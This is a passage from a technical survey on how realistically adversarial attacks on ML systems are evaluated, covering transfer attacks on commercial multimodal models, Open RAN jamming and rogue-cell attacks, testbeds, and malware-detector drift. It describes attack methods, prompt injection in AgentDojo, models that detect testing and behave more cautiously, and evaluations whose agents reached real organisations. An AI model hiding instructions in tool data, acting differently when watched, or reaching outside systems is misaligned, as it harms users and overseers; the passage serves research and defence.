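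The ranking is less useful for choosing a transfer attack. AttackBench scores attacks higher for smaller changes, but a change that barely fools the surrogate may well fail on the target. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while their success on the target kept rising for much longer. One attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run. Researchers often stop after a fixed number of steps, 40 in this case, so they may report robustness that disappears if the attacker runs the attack a little longer.

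Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success levels off, and comparing attacks by running time instead of number of steps. An outsider cannot see when success on the target levels off, and Suya and colleagues found that neither success nor loss on the surrogates was a reliable guide. But the outsider can leave one surrogate out of the attack and use it as a mock target.

### Transfer to commercial services

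Recent tests show that transfer attacks still work on current commercial products, but success rates vary widely. Zhao and colleagues used public image models to alter images so that AI models would describe them as a different picture chosen by the attacker. An earlier method, M-Attack, succeeded 40% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their version, with a better search and different surrogates, reached 60% and 97%. Anyone who had tested GPT-6 Astra with only the earlier attack would have underestimated the achievable success rate by 20 percentage points.

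The reported success rate can depend more on the definition of success than on the attack. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack had exceeded 90% on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), using a success threshold of 0.8, gives the same attack 22.4% on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4. Other differences between the tests may have contributed, but neither GPT-4o figure means much without its criterion. The 2026 paper's own attack reached 54.3% on GPT-4o, perhaps partly because it used five surrogates of several kinds, while M-Attack used three closely related ones.

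Products from one company can also differ in how often an attack built on a surrogate succeeds against them. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack built on a single surrogate succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested the image-labelling services of four Chinese companies. The table shows the percentage of images that each service labelled correctly, without an attack and under three older attacks.

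| Attack | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 64.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 44.8 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 25.0 |
| RAP | 22.6 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 |
| GRA | 25.3 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 34.2 |

MI-FGSM was the weakest of the three attacks on Alibaba's service and the strongest on Huawei's, so a researcher who tried only one attack could easily have ranked the services wrongly. Tencent's service had mislabelled more than half of the images before the attack, so its accuracy of 24.7% under MI-FGSM does not mean that the attack succeeded on three quarters of them.

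Some tests on commercial services are too small to support a comparison between attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 images on Baidu's service and reports an advantage of at least 5% over other attacks, which could be a difference of only three images.

Evidence from malware detection is closer to an operator's security problems. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) ran altered malware through VirusTotal, a service that then combined 70 antivirus engines. Several of the attacks had been trained against EMBER, a public malware classifier, and were good at fooling it. Most of the ten leading products resisted them, but some other engines failed fairly consistently. A surrogate that represented the weaker engines well would have been a poor guide to the leading ones.

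### Using several surrogates and reporting a range

Since transfer depends so much on the pair of models, a researcher should train several surrogates with different random seeds and architectures. Varying the seed shows how much the result depends on chance, and varying the architecture shows how much it depends on her guess about the target's design. The effect of architecture can be large. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), an attack built on a convolutional network made a transformer, a different kind of neural network, give the attacker's chosen label for only 2.7% of images. An improved version of the attack raised this to 9.2%. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which tested models that read marked ballots, some transfer occurred between every pair of models, but for one pair it was only 0.6%.

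The ballot study defines transfer as one minus the target's accuracy on the altered images, so the target's ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks. A better measure would include only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

The surrogates should also perform about as well as the target on ordinary data. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a malware study, the target was 88% accurate and the surrogate 74%, and the experiment used a single random seed. The paper treats the surrogate as adequate, and an attacker might have nothing better. But the result is hard to interpret as an estimate of the target's robustness, because a low transfer rate could simply reflect a poor surrogate. An outsider may know the target's accuracy only from published claims, but she can at least make her surrogates match those claims and each other. For the flow classifier,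 she should match the F1 score on active connections as well as the accuracy.

She can then treat each surrogate in turn as the hidden target, build the attack on the others and record how often it succeeds against the target. Suppose five surrogates give success rates of 12%, 30%, 35%, 48% and 70%. The average is 39%, but an operator learns more from the range, because its own model may resemble any of the five. To simulate a subscriber who only guesses, the researcher would skip the optimisation and apply the same padding to the traffic that each model receives.

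*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, is a detailed example of such a report. It trained surrogates and targets on separate data and gave success rates with margins of error for several test periods. Its attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on files from the detectors' training year and 95.4% on files from three years later. But the random baseline also rose, from 46.2% to 87.6%, so most of the increase probably came from the detectors' age rather than from the attack.

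A range of success rates covers only the designs the researcher thought of. Someone who had trained a hundred varied copies of the public Magika would have reported high success rates for all of them, and the rate against Gmail's model, with its secret key, would have been far lower than any of those.

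## Simulators, emulated networks and laboratory testbeds

A researcher needs a running environment to observe how a network and its subscribers would react to an attack, because neither a recording nor a surrogate model can show this.

A running environment also limits the time available for an attack. A researcher working with recorded traffic can spend an hour computing the best change to a single flow, but an attacker has to finish before the model reads the data, which in some parts of a mobile network means in less than a second.

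### What each kind of environment leaves out

The options differ in how much of the target system is real, and the more realistic ones usually cost more.

| Environment | What is real | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The rules that its makers programmed | Anything they did not think of, including software faults | A computer |
| Open-source software with a simulated radio or simulated sensors | The control software and its protocols | Interference, faulty hardware, physical delays | A computer and much more time to set up |
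| Laboratory hardware | Radio signals or a physical process, on a small scale | Ordinary users, large numbers of devices, the owner's models and settings | Equipment, space and sometimes a licence to transmit |
| Bought or rented product | The maker's own model and pipeline | The owner's configuration and data, and any view of the internals | The price, and legal limits on testing |

This order is only a rough guide, because an environment can be realistic in one respect and crude in another. A laboratory network with real radios and one phone has no other subscribers for an attack to harm, while a simulator with 50 phones has them but calculates their radio conditions from formulas. The researcher should therefore choose an environment by starting from the part of her argument she doubts most. If she wants to know whether a wrong label changes the slicing decision, real slicing software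 with a simulated radio may be enough.

### Jamming a phone in a laboratory network

Several recent experiments concern the third-party applications that help control base stations in Open RAN. Some, called xApps, run on a controller that has between 10 milliseconds and one second to react. Others, called rApps, run on a slower controller whose decisions can take minutes or hours. The xApps share a database of measurements, which some of them can also change.

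Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, used open-source software and programmable radios to build a small network with one base station, one phone and a jammer. An xApp used spectrograms, which are pictures of the signal's frequencies over time, to detect jamming of the phone. If the xApp detected interference, the base station adapted its transmission settings to the conditions; otherwise, it used the fastest setting.

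The attacker was a second xApp with access to the same database and complete knowledge of the model. It changed the stored spectrograms before the legitimate xApp read them. With the largest change tested, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 0%. A second version of the model used four measurements of the connection instead of a spectrogram, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 3.7%.

Chiejina and colleagues tested the effect on service by sending data from the phone for 180 seconds and switching on the jammer halfway through. Under attack, throughput fell and more blocks of data arrived damaged. The team plotted both effects as curves but gave no averages, so an operator cannot easily quantify the loss.

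The deadline changed which attack worked best. The team tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a change in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which refines it over several steps and is normally stronger. In the running network, FGSM did slightly more damage, which the team attributes to PGD taking longer to alter the newest data. A test on recorded spectrograms would not have shown this effect of the deadline.

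A full cycle, from collecting the signal to sending the control decision, took 546 milliseconds with spectrograms. Receiving the raw signal took about half of that time, and running the model took 44 milliseconds. With the four measurements, the cycle took 56 milliseconds. These times are for a simplified interface between the controller and the base station, which skips some of the standard's procedures, so a commercial controller could be slower.

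The damage also depends on the team's network design. Their base station adapted its transmissions only when the xApp reported interference. Commercial base stations normally adapt continuously, using the channel quality that phones report, so failing to detect a jammer might matter less there. The attacker needs a powerful jammer within range of the phone as well as a malicious application. The team deliberately used strong jamming signals and left weaker ones to future work.

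### An attacker who does not know the model

An xApp that can read the shared database does not necessarily know how another xApp's model works. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, published in December 2025, used a similar testbed to study an attacker without that knowledge. The attacker records the target's input spectrograms and its outputs, 3,000 of each in this experiment. She trains surrogate models of several designs on these records, then uses a surrogate to compute her changes to the target's input.

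This made the deadline harder to meet. FGSM needed about 1.4 seconds per spectrogram on a surrogate called MobileNet and 4 seconds on a larger one called DenseNet. If a new input arrives every $T$ seconds and each change takes $t$ seconds to compute, with $t > T$, the attacker misses a share of

$$1 - \frac{T}{t}$$

The team reports that the attacker would miss 64.5% of the spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. Both figures are consistent with a new spectrogram about every half second, which for DenseNet gives $1 - 0.5/4 = 87.5\%$. An attacker with faster hardware would miss fewer, so the percentages depend on the testbed's computers as much as on the attack.

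The team's solution was a universal perturbation, a single change $u$ that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every input. If $C$ is the classifier, $u$ has to satisfy

$$\|u\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big(C(x+u) \neq C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \zeta$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change and $\zeta$ is the share of inputs on which it may fail. The algorithm starts with no change and goes through the recorded inputs. Whenever one still gets its original label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would flip it, then cuts the total back to the permitted size. It repeats this until enough inputs flip.

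The table shows the results on recorded spectrograms for $\epsilon = 0.5$. "Tailored" means the attacker computed a separate FGSM change for each spectrogram, with no deadline.

| Surrogate | Agreement with target on unaltered data | Target's accuracy, tailored changes | Target's accuracy, universal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 98.9% | 1.7% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 22.1% | 37.3% |
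| ResNet | 98.8% | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 38.2% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 47.2% | 72.0% |

ResNet imitated the target almost perfectly on ordinary data but produced the weakest universal change, while MobileNet imitated it much less accurately and produced a stronger one. A researcher who picks the surrogate that best reproduces the target's outputs, as the team's procedure does, may therefore miss a stronger attack.

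Tailored changes look stronger in the table partly because they were more than twice as large on average for the same $\epsilon$. Among changes of similar size, the universal ones did somewhat better on average across the four surrogates whose design differed from the target's, though not for ResNet.

The team describes the black-box attack as comparable to the white-box attack of 2024, but it needed large perturbations to the spectrograms. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest size in the 2024 study, the universal perturbation built on DenseNet left the target model 98.8% accurate. Size may not matter much, because nobody looks at the spectrograms, but it would if the operator monitored the database for unusual values.

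The team used MobileNet for the test on the live testbed. With the universal change, the xApp failed to recognise the jamming, the base station kept a fixed setting, throughput fell and errors rose. The tailored changes often came too late and degraded service less. The paper again shows these results only as curves.

### Switching off cells at rush hour

The same study attacked an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when few people need them. Each cell site in this design has a coverage cell, which always stays on, and capacity cells for busy periods. The model uses the load on each cell to decide which capacity cells to switch on or off. The team trained and attacked the model on 40 days of data, recorded every 15 minutes, from a real city's mobile network.

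Deadlines hardly matter at that pace, but the number of cells can matter. Tailoring perturbations to 500 samples with PGD took almost half an hour, while a universal perturbation was available immediately. This time the universal perturbation had to cause one particular wrong decision. It succeeded in 68.8% of cases with MobileNet as the surrogate, 32.4% with DenseNet and 78.6% with a model that had the same architecture as the target. DenseNet had been the better surrogate in the spectrogram test, so the best surrogate for one component may be a poor one for another in the same network.

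To measure the effect on service, the team used a commercial emulator from Keysight with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at the busiest time. Users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, which could not serve that many users as well, and throughput dropped suddenly. The experiment does not show how long the drop would last. Staff at a real operator would probably notice two missing cells at rush hour and switch them back on.

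The 2025 study also tested defences and found that adversarial training protected the interference classifier better than defensive distillation, although a large enough change defeated both. In 2024, by contrast, Chiejina and colleagues found that defensive distillation restored accuracy to 96% with spectrograms and 98.3% with the four measurements, while adversarial training helped much less.

The training probably explains part of the difference. The 2024 team trained on examples altered by a single small amount, $\epsilon = 0.02$, while the later team used seven amounts up to 0.5. The attacks also differ. Distillation mainly makes a model's own gradients less useful, and an attacker who computes gradients on a surrogate does not need them.

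### A cell that attracts other operators' phones

Each of the two radio testbeds had only one phone, so neither could show what happens to other subscribers. *Rogue Cell* studied the effect on those subscribers. It assumes that different companies own the network's cells and earn money for every phone they serve. A dishonest company could then profit by attracting phones that would get better service elsewhere.

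Four xApps decide which cell serves a phone:

1. One writes reports from cells and phones into a database.
2. Another looks for phones with unusually poor service.
3. A third forecasts the service that those phones would get from each neighbouring cell.
4. The last compares the forecasts and moves a phone if another cell looks better.

The attacker owns a cell and falsifies its reports so that the forecast for that cell is too high. The attacker knows which steering method the network uses, trains a copy of the forecasting model and uses the copy to search for misleading reports.

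The team connected a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones to real controller software from the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project. After every step, the simulator sent its measurements to the controller, which replied with instructions to move phones between cells. The table shows the average number of phones per cell. BS5 was dishonest in the first attack, and both BS1 and BS5 were dishonest in the second.

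| Cell | First run, normal | First run, attack | Second run, normal | Second run, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| BS2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| BS3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| BS4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| BS5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| BS6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

In the first attack, BS5 served about 2.5 times as many phones as before, an increase of 148.5%. The paper wrongly describes this as a "248.5% greater" allocation.

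BS6 lost 6.1 phones, almost as many as BS5 gained. A test of the forecasting model alone could have shown that its forecasts were too high, but not that one neighbour would account for nearly all the loss, or whether the controller would move the phones away again once BS5 became crowded. In the simulation, the number of phones at BS5 rose during the attack but fell in the normal run.

BS3 served 14 phones on average in one of the two normal runs and fewer than 7 in the other, because the phones started in different places. With so few runs, the exact size of the attack's effect is uncertain. But the effect is probably real, because each attack run started with the phones in the same positions as its normal run, and BS5 gained more than six phones both times.

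The team counted phones but did not report what service they received, so the harm to subscribers is only inferred. The team also built a detector that learns what each cell's reports normally look like in the context of the other cells. The detector caught every attack in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. But the training and test data came from the same simulator, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Real subscribers commute and gather at football matches, which could cause many more false alarms.

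None of these experiments included people who react to poor service. The radio testbeds used a program that sends data continuously, the emulator followed preset traffic patterns, and the simulated phones moved regardless of service quality. These environments show how the network's software responds to an attack, but user behaviour remains an assumption.

### How the attacker gets inside

All of these experiments place the attacker inside the network. Chiejina and colleagues assumed a malicious application, and *Rogue Cell* assumed a malicious cell. The black-box study assumed either a malicious application or an outsider with access to the same data, for instance through a misconfigured interface. A subscriber who controls only her own phone could not carry out any of these attacks as described.

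Open RAN's rules make it difficult to install a malicious application. The operator has to sign the application's certificate, the controller checks its identity, and its role determines which data it may use. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* argues that these checks are not enough, because most controllers do not monitor what an application does after installation. The paper compares this to mobile app stores, where malicious apps often get past review.

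*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) claims that training high-performing control models costs more than individual operators can afford, and that this is creating a market for ready-made ones. If so, operators will run more code and models from outside suppliers. The paper proposes a defence against manipulated models, which is an incentive to stress the danger.

An operator could block many of these attacks without changing the ML models. The attacks on the interference classifier require permission to overwrite another application's inputs, which most applications don't need. Read-only access would stop them as long as the controller enforced it. It would not stop a cell from reporting false data about itself, which doesn't require that permission. To stop that, the operator would need an independent source of information, such as measurements from the phones.

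### Whether researchers can obtain ML-powered network equipment in 2026

When Apruzzese and colleagues planned their 5G study, they found no ML-powered equipment they could use for research. This has partly changed. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced an organisation to develop OCUDU, open-source software for the two units that do most of a base station's processing. The founding members include Ericsson, Nokia, AT&T, Verizon and 17 research institutions.

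OCUDU continues the srsRAN project. According to The Mobile Network's *OCUDU moves into big time with major vendor backing*, its new licence lets companies build products from the code without paying fees or publishing their changes. The software works with real or simulated radios, so a researcher can start on an ordinary computer and add hardware later.

NVIDIA has open-sourced Aerial, its base-station software, which already contains ML. Atri announced the plan in *NVIDIA Open Sources Aerial Software to Accelerate AI-Native 6G*; the software was "previously limited to a small group". Aerial includes neural networks that estimate the state of the radio channel, and an interface that lets third-party applications read data from the radio layer and change how the network behaves. The base-station software and a testbed package are now available, according to NVIDIA's release notice. The company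 tested the testbed on its small desktop computer, with one cell and five phones connected over the air.

A researcher in 2026 can therefore attack ML components built for real base stations, but she still cannot get an operator's settings or the models it has trained on its own traffic. Joining an open-source project also does not make a manufacturer's commercial products open. If operators adopt OCUDU or Aerial unchanged, however, she will be in a similar position to someone who downloads Magika to study Gmail. She would have the same code that the operator runs, but would be unsure what the operator has added around it.

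OCUDU and Aerial are new software for base-station units, so they could also correct an imbalance in the research. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) finds that experiments concentrate on the controllers and their applications, while the base-station units remain "significantly under-studied".

### Water plants and cars

An industrial testbed needs a physical process as well as software. SWaT, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. Among other things, researchers use it to study concealment attacks, in which an attacker might overfill a tank and falsify the sensor readings so that an ML-based anomaly detector raises no alarm.

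Recordings from SWaT are also available, and a researcher can falsify the readings in them with a few lines of code. But in a running plant, the controllers may use the same readings as the detector. If a false water level suggests that the tank is nearly empty, the controller keeps the pump on and the flow readings change, so the attacker has to falsify those too before the next reading is due. In a recording, the pump does not respond to the false readings. Researchers can use a working plant to test whether the attacker can falsify the readings in time, though a small plant cannot show how a city's waterworks would respond, with its larger tanks, its staff and its separate safety equipment.

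Researchers can test attacks on road-sign recognition in a driving simulator or on a test track. In a simulator, they can repeat the same drive towards an altered sign a thousand times without risk. But the simulator shows the sign in exactly the colours they chose, while a printer cannot reproduce all of those colours and a real camera adds blur, glare and automatic changes in exposure. An attack that succeeds on nearly every simulated drive may therefore work only at certain distances on the track.

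To measure the difference, she should test the same sign on the same model in both places, at the same speeds and distances, and report both success rates. A research vehicle is better for this than a commercial car, whose tracking and braking software could also cause a difference.

### Mock environments for AI agents

AI agents are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser. Researchers often test them with imitation tools. AgentDojo, for example, is a public environment with mock services for email, banking and travel booking. The agent receives an ordinary task from its user, and the attacker hides instructions in data that a tool returns, such as an email. Because the services are simulated, the researcher can check whether the agent actually sent money, which matters more than what the agent said it did.

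An attack that succeeds in AgentDojo's mock bank could fail in a deployed product that asks the user to confirm payments, filters suspicious text or withholds some tools. The product may also have tools and private data that the mock environment lacks, which give the attacker more targets. An AgentDojo success rate therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools, and it may be too high or too low as an estimate for a product.

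The model may also detect that it is being tested from signs such as placeholder names or an inbox with only five tidy messages. It might then behave more cautiously than it would in use, much as some malware stays inactive in a sandbox. A researcher can check for this by running the same attack with and without those signs. If the results differ, the more realistic version is the better guide to how the model would behave in use.

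### Keeping the test isolated

A test environment that is not fully isolated can harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached three real organisations. An agent that can run commands may use any connection it finds, even if the researcher did not intend it to. She should therefore block outgoing traffic in the network itself instead of relying on instructions to the model, and try to reach outside systems herself before the test begins. Radio experiments need similar care. Chiejina and colleagues ran their network and their jammer at 2.56 GHz, close to frequencies that commercial mobile operators use in many countries. Anyone who repeats the experiment needs permission to transmit, a shielded room, or cables in place of antennas. Cables are the cheapest option, but they remove the reflections and fading that are the main reason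 to use real radios.

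## How operational data differ from the data tested

A public dataset can have correct labels and no artefacts and still differ from the data that the target system meets. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Write $y$ for whether an item is malicious and $x$ for its features. The data then follow

$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

where $p(y)$ is how common malicious items are, and $p(x \mid y)$ is what malicious and harmless items look like. If only $p(y)$ differs between the laboratory and operation, a researcher can correct for it with simple arithmetic. If $p(x \mid y)$ differs, she needs data that she usually doesn't have. One study of malware had both kinds of data and could measure the damage.

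### Malware in a sandbox and on real computers

Behavioural malware detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it creates and which processes it starts. The record of these actions is called a trace. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer set up for analysis. An antivirus product on a laptop can't wait for sandbox results, so it has to classify the program from the trace recorded on the laptop itself.

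In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They had about one million traces from 26,000 programs, recorded by an antivirus company's software on customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. Only about 900 of the programs were malware. They also collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American.

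They trained three kinds of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. They compared the share of malware each detector flagged (the true-positive rate) when it also flagged 1% of harmless programs (a false-positive rate of 1%). The table shows the results for the network that did best on real computers, in versions the team picked for their performance in their training environment.

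| Trained on traces from | Tested in Chinese sandbox | Tested in American sandbox | Tested on real computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sandbox | 95.0% | 60.7% | 11.2% |
| American sandbox | 17.6% | 92.6% | 7.5% |
| Real computers | | | 49.5% |

The paper's headline figure for sandbox training is higher, about 17%, because the team also tried selecting the versions that did best on real computers. A researcher without traces from real computers could not have done this.

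The 49% for training on real computers may be too high or too low. Kaya and colleagues chose the 20 best versions using the test data, which inflates the result. But they had only about 500 malicious programs to train on. In a separate experiment, detection rose from 35% with a quarter of the training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it, so an antivirus company with more data would probably do better.

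### Why detection fell so far

An antivirus product first compares a program with lists and signatures, then examines the file without running it. The behavioural detector receives only the programs these steps leave undecided, so it works mostly on hard cases. To measure this effect, the team resampled the test malware from the sandbox traces so that each family was as common as on the real computers. Detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the detector and the sandbox were the same.

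Much of the difficulty comes from malware that belongs to no known family. It made up 23.8% of the malware on real computers but 4.8% in the sandbox data, and the detector caught 38.4% of it even in the sandbox. Researchers often also make their tests easier by discarding programs on which antivirus engines disagree. When Kaya and colleagues discarded such programs, the detector trained on data from real computers improved from 49.5% to 66.9%.

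The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Almost 8% of those in the test on real computers came from Microsoft, and nearly all were updates to Windows Defender, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does. The resampling adjusted only the malware, so the fall to 63.2% may be an underestimate of filtering's contribution to the gap.

Programs also behave differently from one machine to the next. The team measured the distance between pairs of traces, with higher numbers for less similar pairs. For the WannaCry ransomware, the average distance was 0.16 within the Chinese sandbox, 0.44 between real computers, and 0.67 between the sandbox and real computers. Programs from the maker of the Opera browser averaged 0.05 within the sandbox and 0.69 between real computers. One reason is that a sandbox has no user. The launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads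 updates or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks, and neither sandbox recorded a game starting.

Finally, a detector trained on sandbox data can learn misleading cues. Kaya and colleagues cite a finding that 40% to 80% of malware uses at least one technique to evade analysis. Such malware often stops when it recognises a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace. The detector learned to associate short traces with malware, a pattern that held in the sandbox but not on real computers. In the sandbox, it caught 89.8% of the malware from probably evasive families and 83.0% from the other families. On real computers, it caught 20.4% and 23.3%, respectively, but the evasive group there included only 49 malicious programs, so the reversal could be chance.

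Other false cues came from software that the sandbox companies had apparently preinstalled. The Chinese browser Sogou Explorer appeared in the traces of 9% of the programs in the Chinese sandbox, and all of them were malware, mostly of a type that attaches itself to other software. On real computers, the browser appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. The team found more than 100 such artefacts.

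With the same mix of malware families, detection was 63.2% for a detector trained and tested in the sandbox, 49.5% for one trained and tested on real computers, and 16.7% for one trained in the sandbox and tested on real computers. Varying behaviour and false cues together probably account for most of these remaining gaps, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

### How little the remedies gained

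Kaya and colleagues tried several ways to improve the detectors. In sandbox training, matching the mix of malware families to the one on real computers raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. Adding training to treat two sandboxes' traces of the same program alike raised it to 21.6%. Giving every family equal weight, a standard method in ML research, reduced detection to 15.9%.

In training on data from real computers, using graded labels for programs on which antivirus engines disagreed raised detection from 49.5% to 50.6%. Treating traces of the same program alike brought it to 51.8%.

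The detector was also tested with the option of leaving traces unclassified when they looked unlike its training data. It then caught 25.6% of the malware it classified, but it left 67.7% of all the malware and 46.4% of the harmless programs unclassified. It therefore caught only about 8% of all the malware (25.6% of the remaining 32.3%). The unclassified programs would have to go to human analysts or another tool.

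The traces are eight years old and come from one company's customers, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. Kaya and colleagues argue that the gap itself is still relevant. That seems right, since antivirus products still filter programs in stages and sandboxes still lack real users.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of malicious items, or prevalence, matters even if a detector works exactly as well in operation as in the laboratory. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $\text{TPR}$ the true-positive rate and $\text{FPR}$ the false-positive rate. Out of all items, a share $\pi\,\text{TPR}$ is malicious and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$ is harmless and flagged. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore

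$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an operator's network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 malicious flows and raises about 100,000 false alarms. The same detector looks excellent on a balanced test set:

| | Balanced test set | Operator's network |
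|---|---|---|
| Flows | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Malicious flows | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99,999 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 0.09% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

At one minute per alarm, the operator would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days to find those 95 flows.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. A small test set cannot show that a detector's rate is this low. If a researcher sees no false alarms among $n$ independent harmless flows, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is low enough, she would need about 316,000 harmless flows with no false alarms, and more in practice because flows from the same machines are not independent.

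Arp and colleagues use the term "base-rate fallacy" for ignoring this imbalance when interpreting results. They found the fallacy fully present in only 10% of the 30 papers they reviewed, but 77% of the authors who answered their survey agreed that it is common in security papers.

The relevant prevalence is the proportion of malicious flows among those that reach the model. If a simple filter removed 99% of the harmless flows and none of the malicious ones, the operator's detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100,000, assuming its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. The malware study suggests that the rate might rise, because the harmless items that get past a filter tend to look suspicious.

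### How detectors age

Operational data also change after the researcher has collected the test data. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the relation between the input data and what the model has to predict. For example, new malware families appear, and harmless apps start to use functions that only malware used before.

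Cross-validation hides this. Because it splits the data at random, the model trains on some variants of a malware family and meets others in the test. In operation, it would often meet the family for the first time. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that such mistakes had inflated results for Android malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work, under the same title, to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. A realistic test has to follow three rules:

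- All training data must be older than all test data.
- Malicious and harmless items must come from the same period. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android apps in those years.

The Android malware detector DREBIN scored much lower when its tests followed the rules. With random splits, its F1 score was 0.98 when malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, and 0.85 when it made up 10%. When Kan and colleagues followed all three rules, training on data from 2014 and testing on data from the next four years, the score was 0.47.

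To summarise how a detector ages, they use the area under time. If $f_k$ is its score in test month $k$ and there are $N$ months,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

which is essentially the average monthly score. DREBIN's was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. Shorter periods were less regular. The score was 0.55 for months 43 to 45 and 0.14 for the three months after that, so a researcher who tested on only one of these quarters could have reached almost any conclusion.

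Datasets that follow all three rules can still give different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two such Android datasets covering the same years. Five detectors all did better on the same dataset. DREBIN, for example, averaged 0.88 on that dataset and 0.72 on the other. In the easier dataset, nearly all the harmless apps came from Google Play and most of the malware came from a malware collection, so a detector could partly rely on where an app came from.

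Chow and colleagues also found what they call temporal luck. They trained detectors on one year of the harder dataset and tested them on the next:

| Detector | 2014 to 2015 | 2015 to 2016 | 2016 to 2017 | 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Someone who used only the last pair of years would have preferred MalScan, which was clearly worse in the other three.

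The longest record is that of Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, a dataset of more than one million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained detectors on 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best model's results were:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

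The model raised false alarms less often as its performance declined, so an operator who judged it by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving. Results also varied widely within the later periods, with a standard deviation of almost 30 points for F1.

Few operators would leave a model unchanged for a decade, so these figures are closer to a worst case. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) finds that detection tends to recover when retraining adapts well to the new data. It also reports larger swings on the ELSA dataset than on EMBER. Kan and colleagues similarly found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. The Android figures are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a network-flow classifier would age.

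### What the shift does to attack results

A researcher measures an attack against a baseline, usually the model's performance on unaltered data. If that performance doesn't exist in operation, her estimate of the attack's effect is wrong too. Let $b$ be the share of malicious items that the detector catches before the attack, and $e$ the share of those that the attack then gets past it. The attack lowers detection by

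$$b - b(1-e) = b\,e$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware in the laboratory, and an attack gets half of the detected malware past it. Detection falls by 47.5 percentage points. If the detector catches only 17% on real computers and the attack still gets half of the detected malware through, detection falls by 8.5 points. Laboratory testing would greatly overstate the attack's effect, but it would also miss that 83% of malware on real computers gets through without any attack.

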